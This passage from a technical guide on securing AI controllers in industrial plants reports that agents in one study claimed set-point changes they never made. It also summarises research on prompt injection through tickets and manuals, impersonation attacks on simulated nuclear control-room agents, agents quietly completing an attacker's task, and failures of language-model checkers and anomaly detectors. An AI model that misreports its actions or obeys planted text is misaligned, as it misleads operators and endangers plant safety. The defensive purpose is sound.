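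The attacker doesn't need access to the agent or its user. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that placing text where the agent will find it is enough. Malware on a contractor's laptop could edit a ticket that the agent reads and so influence a PLC that the laptop can't reach. Dividing the network into zones wouldn't prevent this, because the ticket would travel through a permitted connection.

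The harm depends on what the agent can do. Suppose a false ticket states that the tank's level sensor reads 2 m³ too high. An agent that only writes summaries will repeat the error, but one that can write set points may raise the target from 6 to 8 m³.

Many owners don't know whether their AI system can write to their control systems. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In the survey, 26 per cent of AI systems in operation could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents were unsure about another 26 per cent. These figures cover all kinds of AI, not only language models. One reason for the uncertainty is that an AI supplier, a cloud host and an automation vendor may each provide a part, and none of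 them documents whether the whole system can send commands.

### Attacks and mistakes in experiments

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested five models on six kinds of industrial paperwork, such as turning sensor logs and technicians' notes into work orders. They hid malicious instructions in the source document or added them to the end of the prompt. Attacks succeeded in 65.1 per cent of 3,000 trials. Instructions to replace true information with false worked best, and succeeded in 97 per cent of trials with maintenance work orders.

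Attacks succeeded in 89.7 per cent of trials with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, but in only 10.7 per cent with a Claude Sonnet model. However, falsification worked in 45 per cent of trials even with Claude, perhaps because a request to correct a value looks like ordinary work. Newer models may learn to ignore a strange command in a manual, but no model can determine from a technician's note alone whether a sensor is faulty. Watson and colleagues recommend comparing several sources, which at the tank could mean a second level sensor. They invented the documents for the test, and none of the output controlled equipment.

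*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents control of a simulated nuclear plant. Five agents formed the control-room team, and an attacker sent up to ten messages while posing as, for example, a manager, a regulator or a supplier. The researchers replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models. Depending on the model, 8.7 to 12.1 per cent of the attacks caused the plant to lose one of its six critical safety functions.

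No attack defeated all four models, but 50 defeated at least one. Security tests with one model therefore provide little assurance once the vendor switches to another. The percentages don't apply to real reactors, because the simulator is simplified and works entirely in text.

An agent can also carry out an attack while still doing its normal work. In simulations reported in *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), agents completed both their assigned task and the attacker's in 12.5 per cent of runs. An operator who checked only whether the agent had completed its assigned task would have missed these attacks.

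Agents need limits even when nobody is attacking them. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language-model agents change set points on a real air-handling plant run by a PLC. The agents brought the temperature or humidity into the target range in 12 of 14 runs, but a fixed safety layer refused 25 of their 61 commands. Fifteen of these were for a set point the agent wasn't allowed to change, and most of the others exceeded a limit on total change. The agents had to discover the limits from the refusals, so the refusal rate would probably fall if they knew the limits in advance.

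In at least four runs, agents also reported changes they had not made. In one run, an agent reported five changes over more than three hours without issuing any commands. When it noticed that the set point hadn't moved, it attributed this to the plant.

### Defences and how they fail

Telling the model to ignore suspicious text is easy but unreliable. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls defences that rely only on the prompt brittle, because attackers can adapt their text to get around them.

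Using a second language model as a checker has had mixed results. In one configuration tested by Lee and colleagues, adding a safety-advisor agent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 20.8 to 1.4 per cent when all the agents used GPT-5.4 mini. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share rose from 33.3 to 43.1 per cent. Each figure comes from only 72 sessions, so the rise could be chance, but the advisor clearly didn't provide the same benefit. *OperAItor* (2026) tested how a small model handled faults in a simulated chemical plant. The plant stopped 13 times without checks, 15 times with a language model as judge, and 7 times with fixed checks.

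**Read-only access** stops the agent from changing set points only if its login has no write permission. A setting in the agent's own software is not enough. During a shutdown, engineers can try to write a value with the agent's login and confirm that the PLC refuses it. The agent's bad advice can still affect the process if a person acts on it. For example, an agent that can open work orders might send a technician to recalibrate a sensor that was already correct.

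**A list of approved commands** has to limit values as well as actions. The tank's agent may need permission to change the level target, but a target of 8.5 m³ would be dangerous. According to Help Net Security, the SANS report recommends rejecting values outside the equipment's limits, capping how fast they can change and flagging anything outside the normal range. Joo and Kim's safety layer also limits the total change. Without that limit, an agent allowed to raise the target by 0.2 m³ an hour could take it from 6 to 8 m³ in ten hours.

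If the checking software accepts only targets between 5.5 and 6.5 m³, even an agent that completely obeys an attacker can't set one outside that range, as long as it can't change the checks. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) shows one way to do this on a real coating machine, where the agent's commands pass through the same interlocks as those from the operator's panel. Nobody has yet tested that safety layer against a deliberate attack.

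Fixed checks can also block useful work. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) used a simulation to check each set point that a language model proposed for a distillation column. The check corrected 318 harmful proposals. But in one series of tests, 534 of its 590 interventions happened because the operating target was exactly on a safety limit, where even a well-behaved agent couldn't work. Engineers should leave a margin between the target and the limit, or operators will be tempted to switch the check off.

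**A person who confirms each write** may notice a command that is within the limits but makes no sense, but repeated requests weaken this check. If an operator catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and the attacker can trigger 20 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64 per cent, even if the operator never tires. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) found in simulations that human approval without fixed checks fails against repeated requests. The software should therefore lock the agent out after a few rejections.

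The operator also needs information that doesn't come from the agent, because the agent may base both its command and its explanation on the same false ticket. The confirmation screen should show the exact command and an independent level reading. Approval by phone or radio is risky, since one in five respondents to the SANS survey had encountered attempts to deceive site staff with deepfakes.

**A separate identity in the logs** lets investigators distinguish the agent's changes from those of operators and other machines. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend this, but it doesn't prevent an attack, and it fails if the agent works through an operator's login. The checking software should write the log, since the agent's own report may be wrong. The log should include refused commands, the value read back from the PLC and the documents the agent used. Without the documents, investigators might learn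 that the agent raised the target but not which ticket caused it. *From Detection to Action* (2026) finds that research on language models in process plants rarely provides such records, so plants may have to ask vendors for them.

### Whether language models should make safety decisions

CISA and ASD's ACSC write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their main reasons are that the models may not be reliable enough and may invent plausible but false information. They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop.

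Vendors argue that agents help operators cope with too much information and too few experienced colleagues. In July, Emerson (2026) announced five agents for power and water plants. It says they cut diagnosis from hours or days to minutes and that operators "always retain command". iProUP's *Cómo la IA empieza a programar máquinas en fábricas* reports that Rockwell Automation's agents propose changes to PLC programs, and that engineers test these changes in simulation before using them. These uses are compatible with the agencies' advice as long as people actually check the results.

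Other plans go further. Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* describes agents that may "recommend or initiate corrective actions". Siemens wants agents to intervene in production without constant human involvement, for example when a line's energy use suddenly rises. Industriemagazin's *Autonome KI-Agenten bei Siemens* reports that the company intends to start with narrowly defined, supervised uses that a human can override.

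The vendors' case is strongest for diagnosis, where speed matters and a person can check the answer. For safety decisions, the agencies have the better argument. Their concern about reliability may matter less as models improve, but a reliable model can still act on a false ticket. Many safety decisions also don't require language. The tank's high-level switch only has to detect that the level has reached 9 m³, so a false ticket has no effect on it.

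Safety decisions can be hard to distinguish from ordinary production changes. For example, if the tank's target were raised to 8.5 m³ and the inlet then stuck fully open, the level would reach the switch in 75 seconds. Engineers should therefore decide in advance which set points affect a safety margin, and keep the agent from changing them beyond fixed limits. The agent can explain to the operator why the switch tripped, but it should have no connection that would let it change the switch's setting.

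## Detect manipulation while the plant runs

Barriers, tests and fixed limits make an attack harder, but they don't show that one is under way. If malware slowly falsified the level reading at the example tank, the first sign could be the high-level switch tripping at 9 m³. Engineers can get an earlier warning by monitoring network traffic and files, comparing the readings with the physics of the process, or using software that learns what normal operation looks like and reports anything different.

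Each method misses attacks that another would find. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) notes that an attack may affect only the physical measurements, only the network traffic, or both.

| Tampering at the tank | Network and files | Physics | Learned normal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware replaces the model with one that holds 8 m³ | The file's hash changes | No sign, because the readings are true | The level is unusually high |
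| An unapproved computer sends an inflow command of 0.6 m³ per minute | The command comes from the wrong machine | No sign in the flow balance | The inflow is unusually high |
| The level sensor itself reports a growing error | No sign | Level and flows disagree | Possibly an unusual combination of readings |
| The PLC falsifies the level and the outflow together | The PLC's program may differ from the known-good copy | No sign | The outflow may look unusual |

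### Watch the network and the files

Industrial networks are easier to monitor than office networks because they carry the same few messages over and over. For *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues recorded the traffic of a large US water facility with more than 100 controllers. A single industrial protocol made up 95 per cent of the traffic, and 91.5 per cent of the values they extracted from the controllers were constant.

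The tank's engineers could therefore write a short list of permitted traffic. The list would allow the learned controller's computer to read the level and write an inflow target, the historian only to read, and the engineering workstation to program the PLC only during approved maintenance. A monitoring device that receives a copy of the traffic can raise an alarm at anything else.

Some detectors also learn the timing of messages, but this works less well on wireless links. *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (Lenz, Raab and colleagues, 2026) simulated the same process with wired and wireless connections. On one link, messages arrived about every 46 milliseconds with either connection, but interference on the wireless channel raised the standard deviation from 0.37 to 1.47 milliseconds. A detector trained on the wired timing could flag this interference as an attack.

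A computer outside the controller's zone can compare the model, the rules and the PLC's program with known-good copies every day. This check misses changes that exist only in memory, like those made by fast16. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging the inputs and outputs of AI components. Engineers can use these logs for a stronger check by feeding the logged readings to a known-good copy of the controller on a separate computer and comparing its commands with the logged ones.

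For example, the controller tested earlier follows the rule inflow = 0.2 + 0.1 × (6 − reported level). At a reported level of 5.5 m³, it should output an inflow command of 0.25 m³ per minute. If the log shows 0.4, something has changed the controller or the log. This check works for any controller that always gives the same output for the same input, but many language models don't do this.

It can't expose a false reading, though, because the known-good copy would respond to that reading in the same way.

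### Compare the readings with physics

Residuals, which help engineers find altered records, also work on live readings. For the tank, a computer can calculate one every minute from the flow balance:

residual = reported change in content − (measured inflow − measured outflow)

With perfect meters and no tampering, the residual is zero. If malware lowers the level reading by a further 0.05 m³ every minute, the residual is −0.05 m³.

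The simplest test compares each residual with a limit and ignores earlier residuals. The limit, say 0.1 m³, has to be above the ordinary noise. An attacker who keeps the error growing at just under 0.1 m³ a minute never sets off the alarm, and the true level reaches 9 m³ after about 40 minutes.

The cumulative-sum test remembers earlier residuals. Each minute, it adds the residual's excess over an allowance to a running total, which can't fall below zero:

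new total = max(0, old total + |residual| − allowance)

It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the allowance is 0.02 m³ a minute and the threshold is 0.3 m³. An error that grows by 0.05 m³ a minute adds 0.03 m³ to the total each minute, so the alarm comes after 10 minutes. The true level is then near 6.2 m³, and the operators have about an hour before the switch trips. An error that grows by only 0.02 m³ a minute adds nothing to the total, so the alarm never comes and the true level reaches 9 m³ after about 160 minutes.

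| False level reading | Cumulative-sum test | True level |
|---|---|---|
| Drops by 0.5 m³ at once | Alarm within a minute | Still about 6 m³ at the alarm |
| Error grows by 0.05 m³ a minute | Alarm after 10 minutes | About 6.2 m³ at the alarm |
| Error grows by 0.03 m³ a minute | Alarm after 30 minutes | About 6.6 m³ at the alarm |
| Error grows by 0.02 m³ a minute | No alarm | 9 m³ after about 160 minutes |
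| Drops by just under 0.32 m³, then the error grows by 0.02 m³ a minute | No alarm | 9 m³ after about 145 minutes |
| Frozen at 5.9 m³ | No alarm | 9 m³ after about 310 minutes |

The fifth row shows the attack that Urbina and colleagues calculate for an intruder who knows the test and its settings. The intruder uses up almost the whole threshold at once and then stays at the allowance. The frozen reading in the last row goes undetected because the tank gains only 0.01 m³ a minute. A separate check for readings that never vary would catch it, since real sensor readings always fluctuate a little.

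Engineers want a small allowance because it limits how fast a hidden attack can proceed, but it has to be large enough to cover errors that no attacker caused. If the outflow meter reads 5 per cent too low, it shows 0.19 m³ per minute instead of 0.2, and the residual is −0.01 m³ every minute. With an allowance of 0.005 m³, the test would raise a false alarm every hour. Calibrating the meter is the best remedy because it lets engineers reduce the allowance safely.

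In *An RL-Based Adaptive Detection Strategy to Secure Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koley, Adhikary and Dey (2021) suggest letting a learned agent adjust the detector's threshold while the plant runs, so that the detector catches smaller attacks without raising more false alarms. The agent would be another learned component that needs protection.

Urbina and colleagues also tried both tests on a real tank in a room-sized water treatment plant. The PLC closed the inlet at a reported level of 0.8 m, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 m, so to cause a spill the attacker had to make the reading 0.3 m too low without raising an alarm. The test that checks each residual separately prevented a spill only with very tight limits, which caused many false alarms. The cumulative-sum test prevented one at a setting that gave a false alarm every 170 minutes on average.

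The researchers call that rate of false alarms tolerable, but it is more than eight a day for a single tank. The estimate is also rough, because at that rate eight hours without attacks would contain only about three false alarms.

A more accurate model further restricts what an attacker can do. In another stage of the same plant, the attacker tried to make the water acidic enough to damage the filter membranes. This took less than three minutes when the detector used either of two cruder models and more than five with the most detailed one, but none of the models could prevent it indefinitely.

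### When malware falsifies the flow meters too

The flow balance works only if malware can't change all the readings it uses. Suppose the malware lowers the level reading by a further 0.05 m³ every minute and also raises the outflow reading from 0.2 to 0.25 m³ per minute. The calculated rise in content is then 0.05 m³ per minute less than the real rise, which matches the false level reading. The residual stays at zero, and the tank reaches the switch after about 70 minutes, as it would without the check.

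As with redundant level sensors, at least one reading should therefore reach the checking computer without passing through the same PLC as the others. A flow meter at the next tank downstream would still show 0.2 m³ per minute, and the outlet pump's electricity use might also reflect that flow. The attacker would have to falsify those values too and keep all the readings consistent.

### Let software learn what is normal

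Writing an equation for every reading takes too long in a large plant. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) explains that learning from records is an attractive alternative because normal operation is repetitive and engineers can record it much more easily than they can collect examples of attacks.

Most researchers test such detectors on SWaT, a small but real six-stage water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. According to *PhaseNet++* (2026), the standard recordings cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. Researchers also commonly use WADI, a connected water distribution system, and HAI, which combines real equipment with a simulated power plant.

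A detector called GeCo learns equations that engineers can read. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, describe how it tries many simple formulas for each reading, keeps the one that best fits the attack-free records, and applies a cumulative-sum test to the residuals. For one SWaT tank it found:

new level = 1.0 × old level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

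This is a flow balance, with factors that convert flow into a change of level. An operator who gets an alarm can see which reading violated which formula.

Wolsing and colleagues compared GeCo with five other detectors. In their results for SWaT, precision is the share of flagged time that belonged to an attack, and recall is the share of attack time that the detector flagged.

| Detector | What it learns | Attacks found | Separate false alarms | Precision | Recall |
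|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | A formula for each reading | 86.1% | 4 | 94.8% | 79.0% |
| Invariant | Conditions that always held in training | 86.1% | 182 | 97.3% | 69.1% |
| SIMPLE | Four simple rules of thumb | 75.0% | 18 | 70.7% | 86.7% |
| Seq2SeqNN | A neural network that predicts the next readings | 75.0% | 36 | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| TABOR | The order and timing of process states | 55.6% | 27 | 81.5% | 74.7% |
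| PASAD | Typical patterns in past readings | 44.4% | 14 | 32.4% | 71.5% |

Invariant has the highest precision and by far the most false alarms. Precision is calculated from the duration of alarms, so 182 very short false alarms hardly affect it, but each one interrupts an operator. GeCo's four false alarms amount to about one a day. It also found 78.6 per cent of the attacks on WADI and 90 per cent on HAI. However, GeCo's developers ran the comparison themselves and chose its alarm settings separately for each test bed.

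Detectors that perform well on one recording can fail when normal operation changes. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) reduced each of five detectors' residuals to a single score and set the alarm threshold so that 1 per cent of the normal training data exceeded it. In SWaT's later recordings, the scores of four neural detectors exceeded their thresholds during 78 to 80 per cent of normal operation, compared with 1.3 per cent for GeCo.

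Updating what a detector treats as normal can fix this, but it can also make the detector treat an attack as normal. Shi and colleagues updated each detector hourly using the previous 12 hours of data, pausing updates when there were many alarms. They measured how often a random moment during an attack scored higher than a random normal moment, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Updating raised this figure by 20 to 34 percentage points for three detectors on WADI, but lowered it from 89 to 52 per cent for GeCo on SWaT. One attack on SWaT lasts about ten hours, long enough to fill most of the 12-hour window.

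Updates to a detector need the same approval as a retrained controller. Shi and colleagues got the best average results by updating only the detectors whose scores had been high for most of the recording. They chose those detectors using the complete recording, which isn't available while a plant is running.

Language models have done poorly at this task so far. When Lenz and colleagues tried one on SWaT, monitoring the whole plant needed more than the 96 GB of graphics memory they had. When the model monitored one stage at a time, it raised alarms almost constantly in all but one stage.

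Attackers can also shape their actions to evade a detector. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) cut neural detectors' recall by 17 to 28 per cent with no inside knowledge and by up to 99.95 per cent with full knowledge.

### Why published scores can mislead

Many papers report much higher scores than those in the table, partly because they use a scoring method called point adjustment, which counts a whole attack as correctly flagged if the detector flags any moment of it. A program that flags 0.17 per cent of all seconds at random has about a 95 per cent chance of flagging at least one second of a half-hour attack, and it then gets credit for all 30 minutes.

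*An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) used point adjustment to score random numbers as if they were a detector's output. The random numbers scored higher than the study's best real detector on both SWaT and WADI. On WADI they scored 0.96 out of 1 while flagging only 0.17 per cent of the recording.

Researchers have since introduced stricter measures. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them on general collections of time series, not plant data. A random detector that ran once came within 10 per cent of the best real detector's score on at most 11 per cent of the recordings. But when Lyu kept the best of 41 random attempts, it scored that high on 98 per cent of the recordings under one popular measure. This happened far less often with measures based on precision and recall. A good score therefore means little unless the developers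 say how many runs they made.

Complicated detectors may also add little. In *Position*, Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that simple methods, such as measuring how far a set of readings is from the nearest normal set, matched or beat leading neural networks. Developers often don't make such comparisons. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of the field, papers that used SWaT compared their detector with 2.4 others on average, although shared data and measures would have allowed comparison with 10.

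Operators choosing a detector should ask the vendor how many separate attacks the detector found when scored without point adjustment, and how often it raised a false alarm. They should also ask for the same figures for a simple method, such as a flow balance with a cumulative-sum test.

### Add hidden test signals to the commands

Malware that replays old readings, as Stuxnet 0.5 did, can defeat a flow balance because the recorded level and flows agree with one another. Engineers can expose a replay by watermarking the commands, which means making small, random changes to them and checking that the readings respond.

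Each minute, a program could randomly raise or lower the tank's inflow target by 0.02 m³ per minute. The true inflow follows these changes. A recording of earlier readings contains an older pattern, and the chance that it matches the new one for 20 minutes in a row is about one in a million. This check requires a flow meter accurate enough to show the changes.

The signal also disturbs the process. With the example rule, it typically moves the level about 0.05 m³ from its target and makes the valve move more often. A signal ten times as strong would be easier to distinguish from noise, but would move the level by about 0.5 m³. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) warns that this trade-off may be unacceptable in safety-critical systems.

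Watermarking doesn't help against the slow attacks in the earlier table. Malware that adds a growing error to live readings leaves the test signal in them, so the plant appears to respond correctly. Malware in the PLC can also read each command and add the expected response to the recorded readings it replays. Watermarking is therefore most useful against an attacker who can change the readings but can't see the commands.

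### Install sensors that malware can't reach

An out-of-band sensor provides readings without using the control network. It could be a glass gauge on the side of a tank or a second level sensor wired to its own display. Malware in the PLC can't change the readings on either one.

Such a sensor catches the slow error that the cumulative-sum test misses. Suppose an operator reads the gauge once an hour, and the false error of 0.02 m³ a minute begins just after a reading. At the next reading, the gauge shows 7.0 m³ but the screen shows 5.8 m³. The operator then has about 100 minutes before the switch trips.

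CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check an AI system's output against vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. But people tend to stop reading a gauge that always agrees with the screen. A computer can make the comparison continuously, with the sensor sending its data through a one-way gateway so that malware can't use the connection to reach the sensor.

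### Work out how many alarms will be real

Attacks are so rare that even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose an attack occurs during one hour in 100,000, or about one hour in 11 years, and the detector flags 99 per cent of attack hours and 0.1 per cent of normal ones. It would then flag about 100 normal hours for every attack hour it catches.

| In 100,000 hours | Hours | Hours with an alarm |
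|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 | 0.99 |
| Normal operation | 99,999 | About 100 |

Only about one in 100 of the detector's alarms is real. This problem doesn't show up in test beds because attacks make up so much of their data. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) lists 12.14 per cent of the test data from the SWaT test bed as attacks. At that rate, more than 99 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be real.

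CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives. They also warn that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. Urbina and colleagues prefer to report the average time between false alarms, because a percentage rate means little unless the reader knows how often the detector makes a decision. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a detector that decides once an hour gives a false alarm about every six weeks, while one that decides every second gives one about every 17 minutes.

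If a detector raises one false alarm in six weeks, operators can easily investigate it. But if a plant has 50 such detectors, its operators get more than one false alarm a day, and after a few months they may start dismissing alarms without looking.

A second, independent check helps much more than a slightly better detector. Suppose operators check the level against an out-of-band sensor after every alarm, and this confirms 99 per cent of real attacks and 1 per cent of false alarms. In 100,000 hours, about one real alarm and one false alarm are confirmed, so about half of the confirmed alarms are real. This works only if the two checks fail for different reasons. If both depend on the same faulty flow meter, the second check will often confirm the detector's false alarms.

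Engineers should run a new detector for several months without showing its alarms to operators, and count how many it raises. They can then adjust the allowance and threshold until the operators have time to investigate every alarm. If even the slowest attack the detector still catches is too fast for anyone to respond to, the plant needs better meters or a larger safety margin.

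## Keep the plant safe when the controller is compromised

An alarm helps only if the plant stays safe until someone responds, and some attacks raise no alarm. Engineers should therefore assume that an attacker controls the AI and can send any command the AI can, then work out what would still prevent harm. At the example tank, the most dangerous command is an inflow of 0.6 m³ per minute. This command fills the tank from 6 m³ to the high-level switch at 9 m³ in 7.5 minutes. If the switch fails, the tank overflows at 10 minutes.

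### Limit what the AI can command

The simplest protection is to cap each command. If the PLC accepts inflow targets of at most 0.25 m³ per minute, the tank takes 60 minutes to fill to the switch and 80 minutes to overflow. Operators then have an hour to notice the attack.

The cap also slows the controller in normal operation. Bringing the tank from 5 back to 6 m³ takes 20 minutes instead of 2.5, and filling it from empty to 6 m³ with the outflow running takes two hours instead of 15 minutes. If the outflow rises to 0.3 m³ per minute, the inlet can't keep up and the tank runs empty in two hours. A plant that sometimes needs that much liquid has to set the cap higher, but with a cap of 0.35 m³ per minute and the usual outflow of 0.2, an attacker could trip the switch in 20 minutes.

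An upper limit on inflow doesn't stop an attacker from closing the inlet, which empties the tank in 30 minutes. A minimum inflow of 0.15 m³ per minute would extend that time to two hours. But liquid would then keep coming in if the outflow stopped, so the high-level switch has to override the minimum.

Engineers can also limit how fast a command changes. If the inflow can rise by only 0.01 m³ per minute each minute, the tank takes 24 minutes to reach the switch. This limit should apply only to opening the valve. If it also applied to closing, the controller would need another 24 minutes to bring the inflow back down to the outflow, and the tank would overflow in the meantime.

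These limits don't help if the attacker can change them, as the intruder at the Israeli refrigeration plant did. They belong in a device that nobody can reprogram with the AI's login. A mechanical stop on the valve or a narrower inlet pipe is better still, because nobody can change it over the network.

### Let a safety limiter take over

A fixed cap doesn't account for how full the tank is. An inflow of 0.25 m³ per minute is harmless when the tank holds 6 m³ but not when it holds 8.9 m³. A safety limiter checks each command against the state of the process and hands control to a simple, verified backup controller if the command would be dangerous. Engineers call this run-time assurance.

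*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a system saved an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The student pilot had passed out in a turn, and the aircraft was diving. The system levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It didn't have to identify the cause of the dive, just as a limiter doesn't have to identify why an AI controller is overfilling a tank. Engineers can also retrain the AI without having to verify the limiter again. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller even with a limiter in place.

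A limiter has to act before the process reaches its limit. In one of their examples, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. They call a state safe only if the system can stay within its limits from then on. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) gives a simple rule for switching:

applied command = the main controller's command, if the predicted next state is safe; otherwise the backup's command

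Suppose the tank's limiter has to keep the content below 8.5 m³ and checks once a minute. The inlet valve takes two minutes to close from fully open, and proportionally less from a smaller opening. To be cautious, the limiter assumes that the outflow might stop at any moment. If it passes an inflow command of u m³ per minute and then has to close the valve, the content could rise by

u + u²/0.6

The first term is the inflow during the next minute, and the second is the inflow while the valve closes. For a command of 0.6, the possible rise is 1.2 m³, so the limiter passes that command only when the tank holds at most 7.3 m³. For 0.25, the rise is about 0.35 m³, and the limiter passes the command up to about 8.15 m³. If an attacker opens the inlet fully when the tank holds 6 m³, the limiter takes over at its check four minutes later, when the tank holds 7.6 m³.

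The limiter works only if these assumptions hold. If the valve sticks and takes four minutes to close, an attacker who also stopped the outflow could raise the content from 7.3 to 9.1 m³. Engineers therefore have to time the real valve regularly and keep a known-good copy of the limiter's program and settings.

For the tank, they can calculate the safe range in advance. In a more complicated process, the limiter may have to simulate the backup controller's response at every check. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulating the response adapts more easily to changes in the process, but that the forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends.

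The backup has to keep the process safe for as long as necessary. If it only closed the inlet, the tank would run empty 41 minutes after a takeover at 7.6 m³, even with the 0.6 m³ that still comes in while the valve closes. A simple control loop that brings the level back to 6 m³ would be enough. A reactor's backup might have to keep the cooling running.

Engineers also have to decide when the AI gets control back. An "unlatched" limiter returns control as soon as the process is safe again, so an attacker could keep driving the tank towards the limit. A "latched" one keeps the backup in control until a set condition is met, such as an engineer's approval. An attacker could then shut out the AI by triggering the backup once, but this does little harm if the tank runs well on a simple loop.

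Other limiters change a dangerous command as little as possible instead of switching controllers. With 8 m³ in the tank, such a limiter would reduce a command of 0.6 to about 0.32. This interferes less with a healthy controller, but an attacker could hold the tank at about 8.2 m³ indefinitely. The limiter therefore needs an alarm that shows operators how often it changes a command.

### Give the limiter trustworthy readings

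If the limiter uses the same falsified level reading as the AI, its input will be 6 m³ while the tank fills. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) describes a limiter that doesn't depend on any single sensor. The design assumes a maximum number of compromised sensors, but makes no assumption about which ones they are. For every combination of sensors that could be intact, the limiter uses recent readings and commands to work out which states of the system are plausible. It then rules out every command that would be unsafe in any of those states and picks the remaining one closest to the requested command.

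Suppose the tank has two independent level sensors, which read 6.0 and 8.4 m³, and one of them may be false. The limiter has to allow for both levels. At 8.4 m³, the largest safe inflow is about 0.09 m³ per minute. If the tank contains only 6.0 m³, it would run empty at that inflow in a little over 50 minutes, which gives an operator time to read the gauge on the tank. If a third sensor read 6.1 m³ and at most one reading were false, the limiter could reject the 8.4 m³ reading and operate normally.

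The method needs enough sensors to work out the system's state without the falsified ones, and the intact sensors' errors must stay within a known bound. It also needs a safe command to exist, which Tan and colleagues' proof assumes is always the case. In their drone experiments, the limiter ordered the drone to stop moving when it found no safe command. The method worked in simulations and in flight tests with falsified readings. A companion paper, *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025), extends the method to nonlinear systems, which include most chemical processes, but tests it only on a simulated vehicle.

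Malware that can change all the readings defeats this method too, so at least some of the limiter's sensors need a direct connection that bypasses the plant network. The limiter's commands also have to reach the equipment. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained a program to jam control signals, and it crashed every controller in three simulated systems, including learned controllers with run-time checks. The tank's engineers could wire the limiter directly to the inlet valve and fit a spring that closes the valve when the signal stops.

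### Triton: malware in the safety system

If the limiter fails, the safety instrumented system has to stop the process. In 2017, attackers got into the safety system at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, Triton, targeted the plant's Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the malware to a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

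Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reconstructs the attack. By May, the attackers had entered the office network through a badly configured firewall. The buffer network meant to protect the plant was also badly configured. Using stolen administrator logins, the attackers reached the workstation engineers used to program the safety controllers and installed a back door there on 29 May.

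On 2 June, an early version of the malware accidentally shut down one safety controller and stopped the refinery. E&E News reports that Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site and in their laboratory but found nothing very unusual. The refinery restarted after a week, and the attackers had two more months to work undisturbed.

On the evening of 4 August, six safety controllers shut the plant down. The redundant processors in each controller had compared their programs and found a mismatch, which the FBI attributes to bugs in the malware. According to E&E News, the control room staff saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant, and the attackers had probably meant to stay hidden until they chose to attack.

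Idaho National Laboratory puts the outage at ten days and the lost revenue at about $938,000. The revenue figure seems low, since E&E News reports that the company sells more than $9 billion a year, or about $250 million in ten days. E&E News also reports that only part of the complex went offline, which may explain some of the difference.

The attack could have done far more harm. E&E News reports that the intruders had also reached the plant's control systems. SecurityWeek quotes a US government analysis warning that people could be hurt if an attacker degraded the control and safety systems together. The bugs prevented worse harm this time, but ICS-CERT's *HatMan* advises against assuming that the developers have left them unfixed.

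### What separation would have required

According to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), Triton needed both access to the safety network and a controller with its key switch set to "PROGRAM". E&E News reports that the attackers could overwrite only controllers that staff had left in that mode. Properly isolating the network or turning the key out of "PROGRAM" would therefore have stopped this version of the malware.

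ICS-CERT and the FBI recommend the following:

- Put the safety controllers and their engineering workstation on a network of their own.
- Lock the controllers in cabinets, and never leave them in "PROGRAM" mode.
- Show an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a key is in that position, and regularly check who has the keys.
- Scan USB sticks, discs and laptops before connecting them to the safety network.
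- If other systems need data from the safety system, send it through a one-way gateway.

These measures are somewhat inconvenient because an engineer has to go to the safety workstation instead of logging in from a desk. The FBI warns that attackers could design similar malware for other makes of safety system, and that older, vulnerable Triconex controllers remain in use.

An AI controller may read data from the safety system through the gateway, but it should not be able to change that system's program, settings or bypasses. Yokogawa's project at Fadhili, for example, left the interlocks intact. The tank can use a float switch wired directly to the inlet valve instead of a programmable safety controller. The switch has no program for malware to change, though someone still has to lift the float regularly to check that the valve closes.

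### Add protection that needs no computer

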